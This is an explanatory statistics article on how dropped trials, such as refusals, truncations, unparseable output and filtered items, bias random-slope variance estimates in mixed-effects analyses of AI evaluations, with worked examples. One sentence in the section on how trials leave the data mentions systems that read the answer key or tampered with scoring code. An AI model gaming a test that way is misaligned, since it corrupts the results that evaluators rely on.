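# How dropped trials change random-slope variance estimates in AI evaluations

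## Random slopes and dropped trials

In each trial of an AI evaluation, one system attempts one item, such as a maths problem or a coding task, under one condition. A system is an AI model with its settings and its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. The condition is whatever the evaluator chose to vary, such as the prompt wording, the scaffold or the task length. Some evaluators analyse the results with mixed-effects regression, which estimates the average effect of the condition and the random-slope variance, a measure of how much the effect differs between systems. The variance is zero if a new prompt wording helps every system equally, and large if it helps some systems and hurts others.

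Evaluators often drop trials in which a system refused, ran out of tokens or returned something the scorer could not read. Dropping these trials can raise the estimated slope variance, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how dropping relates to outcome, system and condition together. Dropping trials purely at random only makes the estimate less precise. Dropping the same share of failures across all systems and conditions shifts the overall level of performance but not the slopes. Dropping can distort the slope variance when it removes failures (or passes) more often under one condition than another, and the size of that difference varies between systems.

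### From pass counts to a slope variance

Suppose that three systems each attempt the same 100 items under two prompt wordings, with these invented results:

| System | Passes, wording 1 | Passes, wording 2 | Log-odds, wording 1 | Log-odds, wording 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 62 | 0.00 | 0.49 | +0.49 |
| B | 73 | 73 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| C | 62 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.49 |

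The odds of passing are passes divided by failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Regressions for pass/fail data use log-odds because they have no minimum or maximum. Adding 0.49 to the log-odds raises a 50% pass rate to 62%, but raises a 90% pass rate only to just under 94%.

The average change in the table is zero because wording helped A and hurt C by the same amount. Reporting only the average would wrongly suggest that wording makes no difference. A real example comes from *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of the moral verdicts that systems give on stories in different languages. Its regression gave each system its own baseline but estimated one effect of story language for all systems. That estimate was near zero because some systems became more lenient with Chinese stories while others became harsher.

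A logistic mixed-effects model with random slopes lets the effect vary:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + u_s + (\beta_1 + v_s)\,x + w_i$$

Here $p$ is the probability that system $s$ passes item $i$, and $x$ codes the condition as −½ for wording 1 and +½ for wording 2. $\beta_0$ is the average level of performance, and $\beta_1$ is the average effect of switching to wording 2. The system's random intercept, $u_s$, is its departure from the average level, and its random slope, $v_s$, is its departure from the average effect. The last term, $w_i$, stands for item difficulty and is positive for easy items.

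The regression treats $u_s$, $v_s$ and $w_i$ as draws from normal distributions centred on zero, and the evaluator estimates the variances of those distributions. The intercept variance $\sigma_u^2$ measures how much systems differ in overall performance, and $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much items differ in difficulty. The slope variance is $\sigma_v^2$, and its square root is the slope SD. Intercepts and slopes may be correlated, for instance if weak systems gain more from a clearer prompt than strong ones do.

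Treating the tested systems as a sample from a larger population guards against presenting a result that holds only for those systems as a general one. In *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025) describe an example from Clark (1973) in which two researchers test the same hypothesis on different sets of 20 words. Each researcher treats those 20 words as if they were all the words there are, and the two reach statistically significant but contradictory answers. An evaluator who does the same with five systems or a handful of prompts runs the same risk.

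Variants of the equation are already in use. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the log-odds form for pass/fail trials. *Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) fits a linear version to the share of attempts that each system fails on maths problems of different lengths. The US standards agency, NIST, also promotes mixed models for benchmark results, though its *New Report* of February 2026 describes them as established in other fields and still uncommon among AI evaluators.

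The slope variance is smaller than the variance of the changes in the table's last column, because some of that spread is sampling noise. The three changes have an SD of 0.49. Each pass count comes from 100 trials, so each change has a standard error of roughly 0.3. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a slope SD of about 0.39, ignoring the item term for simplicity.

A slope SD of 0.5 is easiest to read as a multiplier on the odds. Since $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65, a system one SD above the average has an odds ratio 1.65 times the average system's, and a system one SD below has a ratio 0.61 times as large as the average. If the average effect is zero and both systems start at 50%, the new wording moves the first to 62% and the second to 38%. Under the same assumptions, about 95% of systems would end up between 27% and 73%, which is a wide range for a change of wording.

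Taking the square root of a variance helps in judging whether it is small. Cabrera and colleagues call a slope variance of 0.006 very small, but the corresponding SD of 0.077 is about two-thirds of their average effect, 0.118. The slope SD also depends on the unit when the condition is a quantity such as task length, because the slope is then an effect per unit. For example, the SD per doubling of length differs from the SD per tenfold increase.

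Groups can also be something other than systems, such as prompt templates. An evaluator who tries twenty templates, each with and without tool access, can let the effect of tool access vary by template. The slope variance then measures how much the benefit of tools depends on phrasing rather than on the system. With enough data, one regression can estimate both variances.

With four scaffolds or fifteen languages, there is no single slope to estimate. Evaluators can instead give each pairing of system and condition its own random term $z_{sc}$ and estimate the variance of these terms, $\sigma_z^2$. This system-by-condition interaction variance measures the same kind of heterogeneity as the slope variance, $\sigma_v^2$. With two conditions, a system's slope is the difference between two independent $z_{sc}$ terms, so $\sigma_v^2 = 2\sigma_z^2$, and a slope SD of 0.5 corresponds to an interaction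 SD of about 0.35. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for systems crossed with scaffolds, and *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for systems crossed with languages.

### What evaluators do with the estimate

The most direct use of the slope variance is to decide whether one prompt format, scaffold or language is fair to every system under test. It measures how much a format's effect varies between systems. If a format lowers every system's log-odds by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, but the more the effect varies, the more the ranking can change.

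Hardy and colleagues turn this into advice on where to spend an evaluation budget. If an evaluator tests systems (here, language models with their settings) through $n$ scaffolds and adds tasks without limit, the reliability of the ranking climbs only as far as

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_z^2/n}.$$

Only adding scaffolds, not tasks, reduces the error that $\sigma_z^2$ contributes. On the agent benchmarks studied, adding any number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. If dropped trials pushed the estimate of $\sigma_z^2$ down, extra tasks would look more useful than they are. Whether this variance counts as error also depends on the decision. It is error when ranking language models in general, but useful information when choosing which model and scaffold to deploy together.

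Others use random slopes to find effects that the average hides. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) studied tokenizer fertility, the average number of pieces a system's tokenizer cuts a word into. On reasoning benchmarks, they could not distinguish its average effect from zero, but the slopes of individual systems spread by around six accuracy points either side of that average. They argue for reporting random slopes routinely. The study had only seven systems, so the spread is uncertain.

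Another use of random slopes is forecasting. Enevoldsen and colleagues explained 92% of the variation between languages from features such as the amount of web text in each, but only 23% of the system-by-language variation. A language's overall difficulty is therefore little help in predicting which systems will do unusually badly on it. Random slopes can also inform decisions about cost. Luettgau and colleagues estimated the effect of reasoning effort separately for each system and concluded that high effort was worth the expense for OpenAI's o3-mini, especially on hard tasks, but harder to justify for o1.

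### How trials leave the data

Every evaluation has a retention rule, written or unwritten, that determines which trials enter the analysis and how to count the problematic ones. A dropped trial is one that was started but is not in the data used to fit the statistical model.

Refusals are the best-known reason for dropping trials. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, filters out responses in which the system declines to answer before scoring its main analysis. Other trials are truncated when they reach a token, time or cost limit before the system finishes. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that one small system overran its limit of 4,096 tokens in 54% of cases, and removed it from their study altogether. Infrastructure errors, such as server timeouts and provider rate limits, come from outside the system.

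Unparseable answers can account for far more dropped trials than refusals do. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) lost 70% to 82% of the responses from three systems, probably because those systems struggled with the required output format. Its analysis excluded these responses and outright refusals.

Reviewers also drop trials for cheating when they find that a system read the answer key or tampered with the scoring code. Most other exclusions remove trials that would have counted as failures, but cheating exclusions mainly remove apparent passes, so they can push a system's log-odds in the opposite direction.

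Evaluators sometimes remove a whole item after the results are in, because they may discover a wrong answer key or a duplicate question. NIST suggests using a mixed model's difficulty estimates to find suspect questions. Many items can also be removed at once. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a subset of the coding benchmark SWE-bench that human annotators selected later. Removing an item for every system keeps the comparison balanced, but it can still affect the slopes if the condition affected some systems more than others on the removed items.

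Evaluations can also drop whole blocks of trials. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning and excluded three of its 60 pairings of system and prompt. All three were in the step-by-step condition and involved two small systems that had mostly ignored the instruction and answered directly. The exclusion is reasonable for studying the effect of reasoning when it happens, but less suitable for estimating a slope variance, because the instruction presumably has the least effect on systems that ignore it.

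Some regression models drop data automatically. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of harmful tool use, fitted a logistic regression with a separate fixed coefficient for each system. Three systems never produced a harmful outcome, making them the safest in the test on this measure. No finite coefficient fits a system whose outcome never varies, so the regression dropped all three and kept the other 27. A model with a random intercept for each system would have kept them in the analysis.

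### Deleting a trial is not the same as failing it

System C passed 50 of 100 trials under wording 2. Suppose that 20 of the other 50 were refusals. If the evaluator scores refusals as failures, C's log-odds under wording 2 stay at 0 and its change stays at −0.49. If the evaluator deletes them, C has 50 passes in 80 trials, its log-odds rise to 0.51, and its change becomes +0.02, so wording 2 no longer appears to harm C. The three systems' changes are then so close together that sampling noise could produce the whole spread, and the subtraction that gave a slope SD of 0.39 now gives zero. If the refusals had been system A's instead, deleting them would have moved A's change from +0.49 to +1.24 and widened the spread.

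Published results also depend on how missing trials are handled. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well systems judge their own abilities, reports a 72.9% fall in one measure of failure between two conditions when it deletes missing trials, and a 55.5% fall when it scores them as wrong. These are average effects, but a slope variance is the variance of such effects across systems.

Studies differ in how they handle unusable responses, and some use more than one method. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, keeps blank responses and generation failures in the data with a score of zero. Enevoldsen and colleagues score unparseable answers as incorrect because they consider giving the answer in the requested form part of the task, but they removed two systems for overlong or near-empty output. *GYROval* includes a check that replaces unusable responses with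 the most common response to the item.

The right rule depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator estimating how often users will get a correct answer should count a refusal as a failure. One who wants to know how well a system reasons when it does answer has reason to delete refusals, though each system's score is then based on a different selection of trials. In a safety test, a refusal may be the correct response. The evaluator therefore has to define the estimand first, which is the exact quantity to be estimated, including how refusals count.

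### Three classes of missingness

Statisticians use Rubin's scheme to classify missing data by what the missingness depends on. Let $D = 1$ if a trial is missing, let $Y$ be the outcome it would have had, and let $X$ be what the evaluator has recorded about the trial, such as the system, the condition and the item.

Data are missing completely at random if $\Pr(D=1 \mid Y, X) = \Pr(D=1)$. For example, a network fault might lose one request in fifty, regardless of the system or question. The remaining trials are then a random subset of all trials, as Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* This is a strong assumption, and real faults often violate it. For example, an outage at one provider drops trials only from that provider's systems.

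Data are missing at random if $\Pr(D=1 \mid Y, X) = \Pr(D=1 \mid X)$, meaning that among trials with the same recorded variables $X$, missingness is unrelated to the outcome $Y$. The name is confusing because missingness can still depend heavily on $X$. Suppose one system garbles its output format in 30% of trials under wording 2, and does so equally often when its answer is right and when it is wrong. Losing those trials makes a regression with terms for system, condition and item less precise but doesn't bias it. Bias is still possible if the regression omits a recorded variable that is related to both missingness and the outcome. For example, if long responses are more likely to be lost and more likely to be wrong, deleting the lost trials can bias the slopes when the regression leaves out response length.

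Data are missing not at random if missingness still depends on the unseen outcome after accounting for all recorded data. Truncated runs are a natural example, because a system tends to use more tokens when it goes wrong on a task. The runs that hit the token limit therefore contain more would-be failures than the completed runs by the same system on the same items. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, simulate an extreme version by hiding every wrong answer to some randomly chosen items.

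Refusals are harder to classify. Qu and colleagues group safety refusals with rate limits and slow connections as external failures that occur completely at random, although they also cite safety mechanisms as a reason for hiding wrong answers in the simulation just described. The evidence favours treating refusals as systematic. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused unevenly across demographic groups on two datasets. A refusal also may not hide an answer that the system would have given, as a lost connection does, so the unseen $Y$ has a meaning only after the evaluator has chosen a target quantity.

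The recorded data can rule out the first class, missing completely at random, but cannot distinguish the other two. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a system's yes/no judgments, could not parse 7.09% of its 84,088 responses. The rate differed between conditions by far more than chance would explain, so the responses were not missing completely at random. Two systems had unusually high rates, 28.4% and 22.3%. No test on the surviving responses can show whether the lost judgments would have differed from them. The study instead calculated its result twice, filling in every missing response first in the way most favourable to its main effect and then in the least favourable way.

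## How dropping trials changes the slope variance

Deleting system C's 20 refusals left all 50 of its passes under wording 2 but only 30 of its 50 failures, which raised its log-odds from 0 to 0.51. That rise equals ln(1/0.6), where 0.6 is the share of failures that stayed in the data. It would be the same for any system that kept all its passes and 60% of its failures, whether it passed 5% of its trials or 95%. An evaluator can therefore work out how a retention rule changes each slope, and then how it changes the slope variance.

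### The retention identity

Let $p$ be the probability that system $s$ passes a trial under condition $x$. Suppose that a pass stays in the data with probability $r_1$ and a failure with probability $r_0$. Kept passes then make up a share $p\,r_1$ of all the trials started, and kept failures a share $(1-p)\,r_0$. The odds of passing among the kept trials are the ratio of the two, and taking logarithms gives

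$$\log\frac{p\,r_1}{(1-p)\,r_0} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

Epidemiologists have long relied on this result in case-control studies, where they deliberately drop people by outcome, recruiting most of those who have a disease and only a small share of those who do not. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* (Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal, 2022) derives the shift step by step for that design. The intercept of the logistic regression moves by $\log(r_1/r_0)$, but the coefficient of the exposure stays the same because exposed and unexposed people get the same shift. In an evaluation, passes correspond to cases and the condition corresponds to the exposure.

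Evaluators cannot count on getting the same shift under both conditions. Write $k_{s1}$ and $k_{s2}$ for the value of $\log(r_1/r_0)$ for system $s$ under wording 1 and wording 2. The system's slope is the difference between its two log-odds, so dropping trials changes the slope by

$$d_s = k_{s2} - k_{s1}.$$

Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, prove the same identity in terms of odds ratios. The odds ratio among the kept cases equals the true odds ratio multiplied by $e^{d_s}$, which measures how condition and outcome interact in selection.

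Dropping trials also shifts the intercept, by the average of $k_{s1}$ and $k_{s2}$ when the conditions are coded −½ and +½. A rule that deletes half of one system's failures under both wordings and none of another's therefore changes the ranking of the systems and the intercept variance, but does not change any slope. With many scaffolds or languages instead of two wordings, each system-by-condition term $z_{sc}$ absorbs what remains of $k_{sc}$ after subtracting the system and condition averages.

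### Rules that leave a slope alone, and rules that only seem to

Trials can be dropped in many ways without biasing a slope. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, show that an odds ratio remains unbiased in large samples if dropping depends only on the outcome or only on the condition. The same holds if dropping depends on both, provided that the probability of keeping a trial is the product of one factor for the condition and another for the outcome. Both factors may differ between strata, which here are systems.

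Suppose that time-outs remove 20% of a system's trials under wording 2, regardless of the answer, and that the parser rejects 30% of its wrong answers under either wording. The system then keeps all its passes and 70% of its failures under wording 1, and 80% of its passes and 56% of its failures under wording 2. It keeps failures at 0.7 times the rate of passes under both wordings, so $d_s$ is zero. Another system could lose 60% of its trials under wording 2 to time-outs and 5% of its wrong answers under either wording to the parser without any change in its slope. Both systems' trials are missing not at random, yet neither slope is biased, so Rubin's classes do not determine whether a slope is biased.

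Dropping trials can shift the slope even when failures are lost more often than passes by the same number of percentage points under both wordings. Suppose a system keeps 95% of passes and 75% of failures under wording 1, and 60% of passes and 40% of failures under wording 2. The gap is 20 percentage points each time, but the ratio of the share of passes kept to the share of failures kept rises from 1.27 to 1.5, and the slope shifts by 0.17.

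Deleting refusals can shift two systems' log-odds by different amounts even when their refusal rates are equal. Suppose that two systems each refuse 10% of trials under the sensitive wording, and the evaluator counts a refusal as a failure. If one system passes 85% of its trials, refusals make up two-thirds of its failures, and deleting them raises its log-odds by 1.10. If the other passes 45%, refusals make up less than a fifth of its failures, and deleting them raises its log-odds by only 0.20. Because the shifts differ by 0.90, a table of refusal rates by system and condition is not enough to judge the effect on the slopes.

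Dropping trials can also bias slopes when pass/fail is a cut-off on a continuous score, such as the share of unit tests that an agent's code passes. Suppose the evaluator drops every run that scores zero, assuming that something crashed. If zeros make up 50% of a system's failures under wording 1 and 80% under wording 2, its slope shifts by ln(1/0.2) − ln(1/0.5) = 0.92, even though the rule refers to neither wording nor system. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* calculates this kind of bias for a true odds ratio of 1.5. The bias was very small when the score only weakly influenced whether a record was observed, even when much of the data was missing, and it grew as that influence became stronger.

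Jiang and Ding also show that the odds ratio among kept trials is at least as large as the true one if the sensitive wording makes trials less likely to be kept, passing makes them more likely to be kept, and the two effects do not interact negatively. Dropping refusals that would have counted as failures usually meets these conditions, so it tends to make a sensitive wording look less harmful than it was. But knowing that every slope moves up is not enough to tell whether the variance across slopes rises or falls.

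The preceding results apply to the log-odds scale. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* explains that dropping trials based only on their outcome leaves logistic slopes unbiased but generally biases linear ones. Suppose a new wording raises one system's accuracy from 50% to 60% and another's from 80% to 90%. If the evaluator deletes half of the failures for both systems under both wordings, the new wording appears to raise the first system's accuracy from 67% to 75% and the second's from 89% to 95%. The gains are now 8.3 and 5.8 points instead of ten each, so a linear regression shows slope variance that was absent before. This effect can arise in the linear regressions of Cabrera and colleagues and the accuracy-point slopes of Uppadhyay and colleagues, even if the same dropping rule applies to every system and condition.

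### From the slopes to their variance

Each system's new slope is its old slope plus $d_s$. The variance of a sum gives

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = \sigma_v^2 + \sigma_d^2 + 2\operatorname{Cov}(v_s, d_s),$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the shifts across systems. If dropping ignores the outcome within every system and condition, all the shifts are zero and nothing changes. If every system has the same shift, say 0.3, the average effect $\beta_1$ moves by 0.3 but the slope variance stays put.

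Once the shifts differ, $\sigma_d^2$ adds to the slope variance, and the covariance can raise or lower it. The variance falls only if the correlation between the original slopes and the shifts is below $-\sigma_d/(2\sigma_v)$. Suppose the original slope SD is 0.5 and the shift SD is 0.3. The new slope SD can then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the correlation. It is 0.58 with no correlation and falls below 0.5 only if the correlation is below −0.3. If the shift SD is more than twice the original slope SD, the variance rises whatever the correlation.

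When refusals count as failures, the correlation tends to be negative. A system that often refuses under the sensitive wording has a steep negative slope because of those refusals, so when the evaluator deletes them, it loses the most failures and its slope becomes less negative. Two small examples show that this tendency can fail completely.

### Two worked examples

Under a neutral wording, four systems each pass 60% of trials and never refuse, so each system's log-odds of passing are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Under a sensitive wording, they refuse 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% of trials, respectively. These rates are exact, so there is no sampling noise to subtract. Each SD below uses the usual divisor, n − 1 = 3.

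In the first example, each system passes half of the trials it answers under the sensitive wording. The system that refuses 30% therefore passes 35% of all its trials. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the system's log-odds are ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62, and its slope is −0.62 − 0.41, or −1.02 when calculated from unrounded values. If the evaluator deletes the refusals, 35 of the 65 failures per hundred trials remain, a share of 0.54. This raises the slope by ln(1/0.54) = 0.62, to −0.41.

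| Refusals | Passes, share of all trials | Slope, refusals as failures | Share of failures kept | Shift $d_s$ | Slope, refusals dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | −0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| 10% | 45% | −0.61 | 0.82 | 0.20 | −0.41 |
| 30% | 35% | −1.02 | 0.54 | 0.62 | −0.41 |
| 50% | 25% | −1.50 | 0.33 | 1.10 | −0.41 |
| **SD** | | **0.49** | | **0.49** | **0** |

The slopes and the shifts have the same variance, 0.237, and a covariance of −0.237. The identity gives a variance of 0.237 + 0.237 − 2 × 0.237 = 0 for the slopes after the refusals are dropped. The full data have a slope SD of 0.49, which would indicate that the wording seriously threatens the ranking of these systems, but an evaluator who deletes the refusals gets an SD of 0.

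In the second example, the refusal rates are the same as in the first, but every system passes 35% of all its trials under the sensitive wording. The systems that refuse more now pass a larger share of the trials they answer: 35%, 39%, 50% and 70%, in order of increasing refusal rate.

| Refusals | Passes, share of all trials | Slope, refusals as failures | Share of failures kept | Shift $d_s$ | Slope, refusals dropped |
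|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | −1.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.02 |
| 10% | 35% | −1.02 | 0.85 | 0.17 | −0.86 |
| 30% | 35% | −1.02 | 0.54 | 0.62 | −0.41 |
| 50% | 35% | −1.02 | 0.23 | 1.47 | +0.44 |
| **SD** | **0** | **0** | | **0.66** | **0.66** |

Now the slopes start out identical, so their variance and their covariance with the shifts are both zero. All of the new variance, 0.431, comes from the shifts, and its square root is 0.66. The system that refuses half its trials even appears to benefit from the sensitive wording.

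An evaluator cannot tell from the refusal rates which of these situations applies. That depends on how the pass rate on answered trials relates to refusing. Scoring refusals as failures subtracts $d_s$ from the slope on answered trials, so the identity also works in reverse. If the slopes on answered trials are unrelated to the shifts, scoring refusals as failures always gives the larger slope variance, as in the first example. Deletion gives the larger variance only when the systems that refuse a lot also do relatively well on the trials they answer. This relation has to be fairly strong, with a covariance between the slopes on answered trials and the shifts above $\sigma_d^2/2$. That could happen if heavy refusers mostly turn down trials they would have failed.

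An evaluator with counts of passes, failures and refusals for each system and condition can compute both versions in a few lines of code. Dropping the refusals also changes the average effect, from −0.89 to −0.41 in the first example and from −1.02 to −0.46 in the second.

### Removing very easy and very hard items

Benchmark builders often discard items that nearly every system passes or fails. Dropping an item removes its passes and failures alike, so the identity predicts no shift. The slope variance can still change a lot if the regression has no item term, because odds ratios are non-collapsible. An effect that is the same on the log-odds scale for every item looks smaller when the analyst pools items of different difficulty.

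*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) gives a small example. One group's success rate rises from 18% to 38%, and another's rises from 62% to 82%. Each rise is 1 on the log-odds scale. The pooled rate rises from 40% to 60%, which is only 0.79 on the same scale. There is no confounding, since the groups are the same size before and after.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of this effect in meta-analysis, reports that the attenuation depends largely on how much baseline risk varies within the pooled population. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) makes a similar point about regressions that omit a relevant variable. The coefficients estimated with and without that variable are equal if it does not vary or has no effect, and the gap between them widens as its variance or effect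 grows. In an evaluation, the omitted variable is item difficulty, and filtering out the easiest and hardest items reduces its variance.

The effect can be large. Suppose that a third of the items are very hard ($w_i = -3$), a third are average ($w_i = 0$) and a third are very easy ($w_i = +3$), and that a new wording raises a system's log-odds by 1 on every item. The wording raises the system's pooled pass rate from 44% to 56%, a slope of 0.45 in log-odds. If the evaluator drops the very hard and very easy items, the wording raises the pass rate from 38% to 62%, a slope of 1. Filtering multiplies every system's slope by roughly the same factor. If the slope SD on individual items is 0.5, the pooled SD would be about 0.23 before filtering and 0.5 after it. The variance would rise almost fivefold, even though no system's behaviour had changed on any item.

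*Benchmarking Strategies for Measuring the Quality of Healthcare* explains the cause as one of scale. A logistic regression can be thought of as predicting an unseen continuous score, with a pass above some threshold. The residual variance of that score is fixed at π²/3, about 3.29, so when an analyst explains or removes some of the variation, the coefficients and variance components grow instead of the residual shrinking. It is therefore unsafe to compare slope variances between regressions with different terms, and the same caution applies to comparing them before and after filtering a benchmark.

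With an item term in the regression, the slopes refer to individual items and the stretching largely disappears. Items that every system passes or fails then carry almost no information about slopes, so removing them has little effect. Removing them does matter if the wording affects hard items differently from average ones, because the slope then describes a narrower kind of task.

The problem is different when the condition is a property of the items, such as task length, because removing easy and hard items then tends to remove short and long ones. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks at ten lengths, each double the last, from 1 minute to 512 minutes. If the evaluator keeps only the tasks from 8 to 64 minutes, the SD of length falls from 2.87 doublings to 1.12. In a linear regression, the standard error of each system's slope would be four times as large. The increase is smaller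 in a logistic regression if systems pass nearly all the short tasks and fail nearly all the long ones, because those trials carried little information.

Standardising makes this worse. Many analysts divide a predictor by its SD before fitting, which here makes the slope an effect per SD of length. In this benchmark, a slope SD of 0.2 per doubling would appear as 0.57 per SD on the full set and 0.22 on the filtered set. The change of unit alone would make the spread between systems look less than half as large.

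### Fewer trials and estimates of zero

Results from meta-analysis help show how much precision an evaluator loses when trials drop out purely at random. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta-analysis* describes a logistic regression in which each medical study has its own log-odds ratio, drawn from a normal distribution whose variance the analyst estimates. In an AI evaluation, systems replace studies and two conditions replace treatment and control, so this variance is the slope variance.

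Morris and Tang (2011), in *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization*, analyse the general problem of estimating such a variance from $k$ noisy estimates. If all of them have the same sampling variance $V$, the estimated slope variance is the observed spread minus $V$, or exactly zero if the observed spread is smaller than $V$. With restricted maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, and an average effect that also has to be estimated, the chance of a zero is

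$$\Pr(\hat\sigma_v^2 = 0) = \Pr\!\left(\chi^2_{k-1} \le (k-1)\,\frac{V}{V+\sigma_v^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2_{k-1}$ is a chi-squared variable with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Dropping trials raises $V$, which makes a zero variance estimate more likely. Suppose the true slope SD is 0.3 and pass rates are near 50%, so that $V$ is about 8 divided by the number of trials per system and condition.

| Trials per system and condition | Chance of a zero estimate, 4 systems | Chance of a zero estimate, 8 systems |
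|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 14% |
| 50 | 41% | 28% |
| 25 | 50% | 40% |

With eight systems, losing half the trials doubles the chance that the estimated slope variance is zero. Estimates above zero are also imprecise. At 100 trials per cell, the standard error of the slope variance, before negative estimates are set to zero, is 0.09, as large as the true variance. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) notes that maximum likelihood often produces unstable or zero variances when there are very few groups, and most evaluations have few systems. A zero from such a regression is weak evidence that a wording affects all systems alike. Morris and Tang add that software may then greatly understate the uncertainty in the individual effects, because it treats the estimated zero as known.

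Random dropping also narrows the spread of the individual slopes that a mixed-effects regression predicts for each system. The regression pulls these predictions towards the average by a fraction called the shrinkage factor, $V/(V+\sigma_v^2)$. In the example above, the pull is 47% with 100 trials per cell and 78% with 25. Even if the regression estimated the slope SD of 0.3 perfectly, the predicted slopes would have an SD of about 0.22 with 100 trials and 0.14 with 25. An evaluator who judges heterogeneity from a plot of predicted slopes will see systems look more alike as trials are dropped. When one system loses most of its trials, its predicted slope moves furthest towards the average, which can hide the system that reacted most strongly to the condition.

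### Re-centring the condition

Analysts often subtract the mean from a quantity such as task length, so that the intercept describes performance on a task of average length. If they filter the data first, the mean changes, and the intercept describes performance at a different length. If the mean shifts toward longer tasks, the intercept of a system that performs relatively well on long tasks will rise relative to those of the other systems.

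If the centre moves up by $c$, the random intercept changes from $u_s$ to $u_s + c\,v_s$, while the slope is still $v_s$. The new intercept variance is $\sigma_u^2 + 2c\,\sigma_{uv} + c^2\sigma_v^2$, where $\sigma_{uv}$ is the original covariance between intercepts and slopes, and the new covariance is $\sigma_{uv} + c\,\sigma_v^2$. For example, if the intercept SD is 0.8, the slope SD is 0.2 per doubling of length, and intercepts and slopes are uncorrelated, then removing enough short tasks to raise the mean length by two doublings changes the intercept SD to 0.89 and the correlation to 0.45. The slope SD is still 0.2. The systems haven't changed, so the new correlation is not a discovery about which of them handle long tasks well.

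This holds only if the regression estimates the correlation. Analysts often fix it at zero to simplify the fit, which is tempting when there are few systems. *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014), which describes a widely used R package, warns that such a regression gives different predictions when the analyst shifts the predictor. It advises using such a regression only when the predictor has a meaningful zero. *A note on the modeling of the effects of experimental time* (2021) reports a simulation in which intercepts and slopes were independent until a shift in the predictor made them correlated. A regression that ignored the correlation then underestimated the SDs of the random effects, and allowing for the correlation solved the problem. Filtering and re-centring can therefore change the estimated slope variance if the analyst has fixed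 at zero a correlation that the new centre creates.

### Where the identity stops applying

The identity is exact for both the pass rate of one system under one condition and the pass probability on one item, but the two versions can give different answers about the same data. Suppose a system passes 90% of 50 easy items and 10% of 50 hard ones, and under wording 2 it loses 60% of its trials on hard items, regardless of outcome. Its pooled pass rate rises from 50% to 67%, a shift of 0.71 in log-odds. On any single item, however, passes and failures are equally likely to be kept, so the shift is zero. A regression that pools the items therefore includes the full 0.71 shift, while one with an item term avoids most of the distortion because it compares trials on the same item.

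The evaluator cannot calculate $r_1$ and $r_0$ when the outcomes of dropped trials are unknown. The scoring rule assigns an outcome to a refusal, but a truncated run could have passed or failed. If a system has 48 passes, 32 failures and 20 truncated runs, its log-odds among completed runs are 0.41. They would be −0.08 if all the truncated runs had failed and 0.75 if they had all passed. The evaluator can use the identity to calculate the shift only after assuming, on other grounds, how many of the truncated runs would have passed.

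A fitted slope variance may also differ from the one the identity gives. *The Role of Conditional Likelihoods in Latent Variable Modeling* (Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh, 2022) shows that the simple shift still holds for each group, given its random effect, when units drop out according to their outcome. But the standard fitting method averages over the random-effect distribution it assumes for the full population, and selection has changed that distribution among the kept trials. The mismatch should matter less when each system has hundreds of trials, because the data then largely determine each system's slope.

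Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh warn that estimates of random-effect variances can be badly off if the true distribution is highly skewed rather than normal. Refusals can easily produce skewed shifts, because most systems may refuse rarely while a few refuse often. The shifts in the second example, 0, 0.17, 0.62 and 1.47, already have a long upper tail. If the last system had refused every trial it did not pass (65% of its trials), it would have had no failures left and its log-odds would have been infinite. A mixed-effects regression would still return a finite slope for it, but the size of that slope would depend mostly on the normal assumption and the other three systems.

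Similar reasoning applies to regressions on continuous scores, though without such a simple formula. In *Uncertainty intervals for multilevel models with missing not at random data*, Genbäck (2026) gives each person in a study of ageing one random slope for memory and another for the risk of dropping out, and allows the two to be correlated. Genbäck derives how much this correlation biases the estimated average effects, but the derivation does not cover the variance of the slopes.

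## Simulations with missing trials and few systems

In a simulation, researchers choose the true slope variance, generate many datasets, remove part of each one and compare the estimates from the remaining data with the true value. Most simulations of missing data in random-slope regressions come from psychology, education and medicine. Their groups are people or school classes rather than AI systems, and their outcomes are continuous scores rather than passes and failures. The sizes of the biases therefore don't apply directly to AI evaluations, but the causes often do.

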